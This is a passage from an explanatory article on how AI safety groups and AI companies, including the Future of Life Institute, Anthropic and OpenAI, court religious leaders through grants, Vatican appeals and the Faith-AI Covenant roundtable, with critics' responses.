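The institute also offers grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for religious projects on the race to AGI. Its *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges* requires applicants to identify moral "red lines". It has also given a grant to two partners, AI and Faith and the Institute for Security and Technology, which are writing discussion guides and making short videos for congregations. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes plans for trials at churches in Southern California and at mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that decisions about AI are too important to make without religious traditions, and that clergy bring "the trust of millions".

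That trust also gives campaign groups a reason to seek clergy's support. The Future of Life Institute already had a position on superintelligence when it approached them. At a Vatican forum in October 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, urged the Catholic Church to distinguish helpful AI tools from the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". Moore and Samuel Rodriguez made a similar distinction in their letter to Trump, which Moore launched at an event where he and Tegmark were panelists.

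In September 2025 Tegmark joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in a working group that Benanti led at the Vatican. The group appealed to Pope Leo for red lines, including a ban on superintelligence. Its text, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, also blames AI for widening inequality, concentrating power and damaging the environment. The Christian and Jewish leaders proposed their own red line six weeks later, at a summit that Benanti helped open.

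The American Security Foundation has an agenda too. Its profile on The Giving Block, a donation website, describes a faith-based coalition that the foundation manages to advance AI "security, safety, and alignment", and a plan to turn this work into government policy. The foundation also wants America and its allies to lead in the technology. Its undated fundraising document, *Organization Overviews*, seeks $2.25 million over three years for a communications hub intended to make AI safety a mainstream concern. The foundation therefore wanted religious support for AI safety, and it also arranged the statement in which religious leaders expressed that support.

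None of this shows that the leaders were insincere. Jews and Christians condemned the worship of human creations long before computers existed, so Tegmark's phrase about a digital god may have appealed to them because it resembled their existing beliefs. The institute may also choose partners who already share its fears. That would make its influence on them as hard to measure as the effect of safety research on safety researchers' opinions.

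Religious leaders with ties to the institute also don't simply repeat its views. Jones helped write the interfaith draft, but its summary of religious concerns covers war, the environment, unequal access, young people, privacy and belief. Its recommendations to governments include a ban on autonomous weapons and a task force on children, but none deals with superintelligence. In June 2026 the institute's religions team held a meeting in Washington on the pope's encyclical, and *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a discussion of the encyclical's call for "digital sobriety". A clearer sign of independence would be a grant recipient that publicly rejected the institute's position on superintelligence and kept its funding.

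### The Faith-AI Covenant

AI companies have also approached clergy. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York in spring 2026 for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Participants included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group that also works against extremism and human trafficking, organised the roundtable.

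Its main partner is Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later entered British politics. International Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* identifies her as chief executive of Precognition. Shields argues that regulation can't keep up with AI, that religious leaders have experience in looking after people's "moral safety", and that most of the people building AI want to do it right. She hopes the meetings will lead to norms, informed by many faiths, that companies will follow.

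Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the non-profit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the effort is "at best" a distraction. She thinks Silicon Valley naively expected to find universal ethical principles, learned that there are none, and is now turning to religion to deal with the ambiguity. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended, says that religious communities "see priorities differently", which partly supports Chowdhury's view.

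Supporters could reply that people can agree on a rule for different reasons. A Buddhist, a Sikh and a Catholic can all oppose a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide. But vaguer wording is usually easier to agree on. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call before leaders of other faiths did, and a company can endorse transparency and inclusion without giving up a product. Companies would have to commit to more if a covenant named something they must not build.

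Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that such talks assume companies will "build all this stuff" and leave people to discuss only how to make the result good. He wants people to question whether to build these systems at all. This criticism fits the Covenant better than the Rome statement, whose signatories do ask whether anyone should build superintelligence. The two kinds of outreach differ in a similar way, because the Future of Life Institute wants religious leaders to help stop something, while companies have a commercial reason to want their approval for something they are already making.

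Boyd, the institute's liaison with religious groups, sees "some aspect of PR" in the companies' interest. He also thinks they are belatedly recognising a moral obligation and that some of their staff have earnest questions. His employer competes with the companies for the attention of clergy, which makes his favourable view of their motives somewhat more credible.

Anthropic has been the most active company, at least in public. Religious leaders helped with the document that sets out the values of its Claude models, and the company has refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Richardson reports that in March 2026 a group of American Catholic ethicists filed a court brief supporting its refusal on autonomous weapons. The ethicists lent Anthropic religious authority, but for a view the Vatican had defended at the United Nations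 since 2013, so the company did not have to persuade them of it.

If a company changed its plans because clergy objected, that would be clearer evidence of religious influence. In May 2026 it was still uncertain how far the companies were acting on what religious leaders told them. Anthropic publishes the document, but outsiders would learn more if it also published the advice those leaders gave and explained what it had rejected.
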